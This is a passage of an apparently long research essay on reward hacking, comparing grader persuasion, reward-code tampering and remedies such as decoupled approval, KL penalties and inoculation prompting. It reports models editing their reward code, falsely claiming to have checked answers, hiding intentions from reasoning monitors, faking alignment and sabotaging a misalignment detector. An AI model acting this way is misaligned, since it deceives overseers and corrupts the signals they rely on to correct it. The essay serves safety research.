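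If the same disposition, a readiness to do whatever gets a high score, leads a policy both to manipulate a judge and to edit reward code, that would be a good reason to put both in one category. A developer who saw a policy flattering its judge could then treat the flattery as a warning about what the policy might do with access to the code. Under the fixed-grader view, flattery would not be such a warning, because that view implies nothing about what a policy would do to a reward file it has never had a chance to edit.

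The evidence for a shared disposition comes from three experiments, and none of them starts with a policy that learned only to persuade a language-model grader:

| Experiment | What the model learned first | What it did in a new setting |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood's models, tested by Højmark and colleagues | To edit unit-test files | Followed the supposed style preferences of a grader more closely |
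| Anthropic's 2024 curriculum | To flatter users and alter a checklist | Edited its reward code in 45 of 32,768 trials |
| Hacker-Opus | To exploit 80 environments | Was willing to alter its reward function, among other things |

Redwood's models are evidence for a link in the opposite direction, from tampering with files to pleasing a grader on small points of style. The 2024 curriculum begins with flattery, but the model also learned to falsify a checklist before it saw the reward code, so it may have carried over a willingness to change records rather than a wish to please. Hacker-Opus learned from environments whose hacks Anthropic did not separate by type. Even if some of them let the model persuade a judge, others could have taught it to interfere with tests or files, and we can't tell from the final model which ones mattered.

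Researchers could isolate the effect of persuasion by training one policy, without access to files or tools, against a judge that can be misled by false claims that an answer was checked. A second policy would get the same tasks and the same amount of training, but be rewarded for correct answers. Both would then do new tasks in an environment where they could edit the reward code. If the first policy tampered more often than the second, the cause would be learning to persuade a judge. Adding a third policy, trained only to exploit test files, would show whether learning to persuade leads to code editing as often as learning to interfere with files does.

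If tampering were as rare as in the 2024 curriculum, such an experiment would need about 2,200 trials for a 95% chance of seeing it even once. Finding no tampering in a few hundred trials would be very weak evidence that the policy never tampers.

A positive result would justify treating a false claim of checking as an early sign of code editing, at least in policies that can access their own reward code, though the two acts would still differ.

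### How often current models cheat

Released models differ enormously in how often they exploit their tasks. In late 2026 the security company Gray Swan published rates in its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares models on 17 criteria. One criterion is reward hacking, where a model breaks the rules of a task to get a higher score without doing the work. Fakti.bg, a Bulgarian news site, gives these figures:

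| Model | Developer | Reward-hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The rate for GPT-6.2 Astra covers 25 scenarios. Fakti.bg does not break the figures down by type of grader or say whether any scenario used a language model as the judge, so we can't read them as rates of grader persuasion. They also don't show motives, since a model could reach 62.8% through one habit that suited many of the scenarios. The low rates suggest that training a highly capable model doesn't inevitably lead to reward hacking, although a model that recognised the scenarios as tests might have behaved better than usual.

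Studies disagree about whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero compares several and finds that more capable models generally cheated more in a report from Cursor, a coding software company, and on the benchmark ImpossibleBench. The exceptions were OpenAI's GPT models in Cursor's report and Anthropic's Claude models on ImpossibleBench. On another benchmark, SpecBench, more capable models cheated less. A benchmark's tasks and a developer's training methods may matter as much as capability.

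Gray Swan's tracker also measures whether instructions hidden in a prompt can change a model's behaviour, which is relevant to these models as graders, not as policies. Fakti.bg reports that such attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 64.7% against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The tests may not have involved grading, but if the differences carried over, a policy that wrote instructions to its grader would rarely gain reward from them with Gemini as the grader and would nearly always gain some with Nemotron, whatever its reason for writing them.

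## What each diagnosis recommends, and what has worked

If the problem is tampering, the remedy is to give the grader evidence that the policy didn't write; if it is overoptimization, the remedy is a better grader or less training against it. If the policy's aims matter most, a developer should try to change what the policy learns from being rewarded for cheating. Some of these remedies remove the reward for text aimed at the grader. Others only make such text rarer or limit its harm, so further training may bring it back.

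### Scoring a record of what happened

In the grid with fake diamonds, the reward depends only on the latest image. Everitt and colleagues describe one remedy, a history-based reward, which depends on everything the agent has done and observed. It could reward the agent only for taking one step up, one step to the right and stopping, which is the best way to gather the diamond. An agent that covered its lens instead would get nothing. Such a reward function exists for any task that some deterministic policy performs reliably, because the history shows whether the agent has followed that policy. However, a designer who could write down the right policy wouldn't need to train an agent. A useful history-based reward has to detect success by routes the designer hasn't thought of, which is much harder.

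For a policy that uses tools, the history is a log kept by the software that runs them. Suppose that in the "I checked this" example the log records whether a check took place, and that checking raises accuracy from 60% to 90%. A grader that scores by the log adds nothing for the sentence and 0.3 for the check. GRPO then reinforces checking, and if every response comes to include a check, the score and the accuracy both reach 0.9. Scoring by the log removes the incentive to make false claims, but it creates a smaller incentive to run checks that test nothing, since these are logged too.

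A policy without tools leaves no such log. The closest substitute is its written reasoning, but the policy writes that too. Rogero warns that when developers include monitoring of this reasoning in the training signal, models can learn to hide their intentions and keep cheating.

A simpler option is to pass only the extracted answer to the grader. A sentence like "I checked this" then can't raise the reward, because the grader never receives it. This works for mathematics and short factual questions but not for essays, where the text is the answer. The extraction also has to be strict. The judge that Lyu and colleagues used received only a boxed answer or the end of the response, and a policy still learned to fool it with worthless strings. Their problems all had whole-number answers, so a short program could have rejected most of those strings before they reached the judge.

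### Scoring what the agent believes

Everitt and colleagues also discuss Bill Hibbard's proposal to base the reward on the agent's beliefs. An agent that plans ahead often keeps a belief state, an internal summary of what it has learned about the world. If the reward function uses this summary instead of the camera image, the agent gets no extra reward for taping a picture of a diamond to the lens, because the summary records that the diamond is fake.

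The proposal works only if the reward function interprets the belief state correctly. The agent's observations must also sometimes show whether it is making progress, or its beliefs won't track the task. Finally, the way the agent encodes its beliefs must stay stable. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that is 90% confident that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2. One predictive model might encode this as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9), so a change of model could make the same reward function encourage the opposite behaviour. They show that an agent has no instrumental goal to influence its predictive model if it plans as though that model will never change, the reward function is fixed, and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

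For a language model, the equivalent would be a classifier that uses the policy's activations to detect whether the policy represents its answer as checked. The stability assumption is a problem here because GRPO changes the weights that produce the activations, and it would reinforce any change that made the classifier detect a check. The policy wouldn't need to plan this, so a result about what an agent has reason to do doesn't rule it out. A belief-based reward would also fully reward a wrong answer that the policy believed.

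### Asking about a different action

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposed a remedy for agents that can corrupt their own feedback. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent receives feedback on an action after taking it, so the action may have altered the feedback. In decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy, takes one, and asks a supervisor how good the other would be. It learns only from that answer.

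Suppose an agent can either work, which deserves a score of 1, or tamper, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next feedback it receives. It chooses each option half the time.

| Action the supervisor scores | Feedback if the agent also carries out that action | Average feedback if it draws the action it carries out independently |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 6 |
| Tamper | 10 | 5 |

Independent draws spread the bonus evenly over both answers, so working comes out ahead. In general, if *k* is the action in the question, δ its true approval, π(*k*) its probability and *c* the corruption, the expected update is

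E[(δ + *c*) ∇log π(*k*)] = E[δ ∇log π(*k*)] + E[*c*] · E[∇log π(*k*)]

The last factor is always zero because the probabilities of all the actions sum to one. Corruption therefore adds noise but doesn't push the policy in any direction. The proof requires the corruption to add the same amount whichever action the question is about.

Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The world stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push. The table shows how often each agent tampered and how much true reward it collected.

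| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward stored out of the agent's reach | 6% | 14.8 |

Learning from approval accounted for most of the reduction in tampering, even without decoupling. An agent trained this way considers only its next action, so it doesn't look for blocks to push, although it will push one it happens to pass. Decoupling then reduced tampering to the rate of an agent that gained nothing from tampering. The approval in this experiment came from a network trained on the true rewards, so it was more accurate than approval from most human supervisors would be.

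Decoupling does little about text aimed at a grader, because the grader has to read the whole response it scores, including any sentence that raises the score. Uesato and colleagues call actions that specifically raise their own feedback "self-aggrandizing", and acknowledge that these violate the assumption behind their proof. If a policy carried out one response and submitted another for grading, "I checked this" in the submitted response would still earn its extra 0.3. GRPO already cancels any bonus shared equally by every response in a group, because it subtracts the group's mean.

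Decoupled approval is a poor remedy for persuasion, but it works well against some reward-function tampering by agents that could edit the grader's code or prompt. If a supervisor scores a proposed command that the agent hasn't run, the command can't alter its own score.

### Training less against the grader

The usual way to limit overoptimization is a penalty for moving away from the initial policy. The policy then maximises

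expected reward − β · KL

where KL is the divergence from the initial policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this objective multiplies the initial probability of each response by a factor proportional to exp(reward/β). The table applies this rule to the "I checked this" example.

| β | Responses with the sentence | Mean score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 0.77 | 0.75 |
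| 0.3 | 73% | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 95% | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| 0 (no penalty) | 100% | 0.90 | 0.75 |

The penalty makes the sentence rarer, but writing it still raises the reward. The penalty would also discourage a real improvement, such as learning to check the work, just as much as an empty claim. And some manipulation requires little change to the policy. Putting the sentence in every response adds only log 2, or about 0.7 nats, of divergence, so a penalty loose enough to permit much useful learning will permit this too.

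Liu and colleagues saw no improvement from a KL penalty when they trained either their language-model judges or their policies, so they left it out by default.

Early stopping limits the distance directly. It would have helped the policy that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with a weak grader, which did best on an outside test partway through training. But a developer needs a trustworthy measure to know when to stop. In Liu and colleagues' runs with reasoning judges, the gold standard's scores kept rising as the policy learned to fabricate usage policies, so a developer relying on those scores would have had reason to continue. In Wang's runs against frozen judges, accuracy barely rose at any point, so stopping early would have saved little except computing time.

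### Combining several graders

Another approach is to score each response with several reward models and reduce the score when they disagree, for example by subtracting the standard deviation of their scores from the mean. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in earlier work, such ensembles slowed reward hacking but didn't prevent it.

Their measurements suggest why. They trained two reward models on the same preferences with different random seeds, then measured how the models' disagreement correlated with a gold score. The correlation was −0.05 on ordinary responses, so disagreement was almost useless for predicting quality, but it was −0.70 on responses designed to exploit one of the models. A large disagreement is therefore a useful warning, but penalising every small one mostly adds noise. Reward models can also share a mistake.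 If every model in an ensemble has learned that "I checked this" accompanies good answers, they all reward the phrase, and there is no disagreement to penalise.

Asking one judge several times doesn't help with consistent errors either. Zhao and colleagues found that neither majority voting nor asking the judge to reason first reliably protected against empty openers, and both could make the problem worse. If a judge has a 67% chance of accepting a worthless string on each reading, a majority of five independent verdicts will accept it about 80% of the time.

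### Training graders on their mistakes

Zhao and colleagues had more success with retraining. They started from 160,000 graded examples, sampled 20,000 of them, and had GPT-4o-mini write a new step-by-step solution for each. They kept only the first sentence of each solution, which usually says what the problem requires without solving any of it, and labelled it incorrect. None of these sentences matched the ten strings they used for testing. They then fine-tuned models of 7 and 32 billion parameters on the combined 180,000 examples and called the resulting models Master-RMs.

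Another grader was trained from the same 7-billion-parameter model on only the original 160,000 examples, so a comparison with it shows the effect of the added sentences. The table gives average false-positive rates in percent. The last column covers six of the ten strings.

| Grader (7 billion parameters) | General questions | Open-ended reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 9.0 | 18.3 |
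| Fine-tuned on the original examples | 0.1 | 7.6 |
| Fine-tuned with the added sentences (Master-RM) | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Ordinary fine-tuning alone removed nearly all the errors on the general questions, but the added sentences made a clear difference on the open-ended ones. The larger Master-RM did less well on the open-ended questions, with an average error rate of 3.5% on the same six strings. The smaller one agreed with human graders on real responses with a Cohen's kappa of 0.90, so it had not simply become harsher.

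These rates apply to known kinds of worthless response. A policy in training may find others, as Lyu and colleagues' policy did when a filter blocked its favourite pattern. Bukharin and colleagues therefore trained a second policy to search for a reward model's weaknesses. They rewarded this attacker for responses that the target model scored above average and another reward model scored low:

attacker's reward = target's score − λ · other model's score

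Here λ is a weight, usually above 1. A response that the target scored below average always earned less. The attacker found responses with no punctuation, or with random text in the middle, that leading reward models scored highly.

Bukharin and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the target reward model preferred the attacker's response to another response that a gold standard ranked higher. In a test with a larger reward model as the gold standard, the attacker succeeded on 100% of held-out prompts, while a policy deliberately trained for too long against the same target succeeded on 7.6%. Against three leading reward models with up to 340 billion parameters, the attacker succeeded more than 80% of the time.

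They then added about 1,000 pairs to the preference data, each with an ordinary good response marked as better than an attack, and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds of this, the same attack procedure no longer worked. The change substantially delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it. Policies could train against the resulting reward models for three times as many steps before hacking appeared.

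The attacker is also poor at finding claims that would deceive any reader, because it earns a high reward only when the two reward models disagree. With λ = 2, a persuasive false claim that scores 2 with both models earns −2, while nonsense that scores 1 with the target and −2 with the other model earns 5. The method is therefore good at finding errors peculiar to one model.

Changing the grading prompt takes less work than retraining, but a judge can apply a rule against manipulation only to manipulation it detects. The rule that Liu and colleagues added didn't stop the invented usage policies.

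### Giving permission to cheat

A developer who can't close every loophole may still be able to limit what the policy learns from exploiting one. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model hints about how to cheat on programming tasks and trained it in real coding environments. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that the model learned to cheat and also developed behaviors nobody had trained it to show. It began to consider harmful goals and pretend to be aligned, and when asked to help with code for the safety study itself, it produced a deliberately weak tool for detecting misalignment.

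The researchers' remedy, inoculation prompting, was to say in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but it misbehaved much less elsewhere. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) gives the reported reduction as 75% to 90%. Prompts that sternly forbade cheating made the wider misconduct worse. The proposed explanation is that models learn to associate cheating with bad character from their initial training text. Cheating breaks no rule when the prompt permits it, but when training rewards cheating that the prompt forbids, it also strengthens the idea of being an assistant that breaks rules.

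*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced the effect with Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that a model could hardly pass without cheating. Models that learned to cheat without permission became more misaligned, while those that had permission scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat. But the paper also cites a replication by Golechha and colleagues that found no measurable benefit on other models, so the effect may depend on the model or the training.

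Jose and Stastny then tried to give the permission in advance. They trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, then ran the same reinforcement learning without the special prompt. The model spoke favourably of reward hacking and defended this opinion under challenge. Yet after learning to cheat it was more misaligned than the models without any inoculation. Its score ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for theirs. A stated belief about cheating evidently doesn't have the same effect as permission in the prompt. (Højmark and colleagues also changed beliefs with synthetic documents, but they measured behaviour straight afterwards and did no further reinforcement learning, so this failure doesn't contradict their results.)

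### Misconduct that returns with the prompt

Permission in the prompt may hide the wider misconduct instead of preventing it. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad behaviour with an inoculation prompt, then tested them with other prompts. The models usually looked well behaved without a system prompt. They misbehaved again when the test prompt resembled the inoculation prompt, and sometimes even when the test prompt meant the opposite of the inoculation prompt or was an innocent request to be truthful.

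These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, often on text that another model had written. Anthropic's model learned from its own responses and reasoned before answering, and both seem to help. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions. When they later repeated the inoculation prompt, 21.6% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if it had learned from another model's text, and 11.6% if it had learned from its own. In a similar experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 18.4% without reasoning in the training data and 3.1% with it.

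Khalifa and colleagues found that two Qwen models cheated on nearly every arithmetic puzzle when given a training prompt that pointed to the loophole, but hardly cheated without it. The low rate without the prompt is a benefit, but the models could cheat again if something in later use resembles that prompt.

Inoculation doesn't fix the reward, so a policy permitted to write "I checked this" falsely would still write it, and the gap between score and accuracy would still be 0.15. Jose and Stastny note that inoculation prompts can speed up the learning of reward hacks. None of these experiments involved a policy that had learned to persuade a language-model judge. The evidence that cheating leads to wider misconduct comes mainly from coding tasks, and nobody has shown that false claims of checking have the same effect.

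### Whether a successful remedy confirms its diagnosis

A remedy can work even if the diagnosis behind it is wrong. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the grading prompt, their grader stopped accepting empty openers on grade-school mathematics. This fix changed the grader's input, even though the openers had never given the grader false evidence. A developer could also deal with the sentence "I checked this" by retraining the grader on the policy's latest responses. The grader would learn that the sentence no longer predicts anything and give every response 0.75, which closes the gap. This would work even if the policy had broken a real link between checking and saying so, which is the clearest case of tampering. However, honest reports of checks would then earn no extra reward either.

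Failure can be more informative. Suppose developers improved a grader until it caught every visible error, but it still rewarded false reports of events it couldn't see. The obvious explanation would then be that the grader lacked information about those events, which more training on text would not supply.

The success of inoculation shows that two policies can cheat equally often for the same rewards and still behave differently elsewhere, so the response and the score don't determine everything that training teaches. But it doesn't establish the view based on motives, because a policy could have learned to associate cheating with a certain kind of prompt without trying to please a grader.

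All three views support giving the grader evidence that the policy didn't write. Such evidence restores the link between the facts and the grader's input, leaves the policy fewer grader errors to exploit, and gives a reward-seeker a reason to do the work. Rogero reports broad agreement that making tests and environments harder to exploit reduces reward hacking, though more capable models also find more ways to cheat.

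Supporters of either diagnosis can also agree to keep one trusted check out of training. The tampering detector that Uesato and colleagues built caught every case of tampering by an agent it hadn't seen before. Once its verdicts became part of the reward, an agent learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered without being stopped in 46% of episodes. Uesato and colleagues suggest using such a detector to decide whether to deploy a system. A policy can still learn to evade a check it never trains against, as Liu and colleagues' policy did with their gold standard, so the check should differ as much as possible from the training grader.

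Inoculation has less general support. It helps little if the policy has only a harmless verbal habit, and Rogero notes that its developers recommend it as one layer of defence among several. Essays and other work whose quality lies entirely in the text often have no log or reference answer to check against, so developers have to rely on better graders and shorter training.
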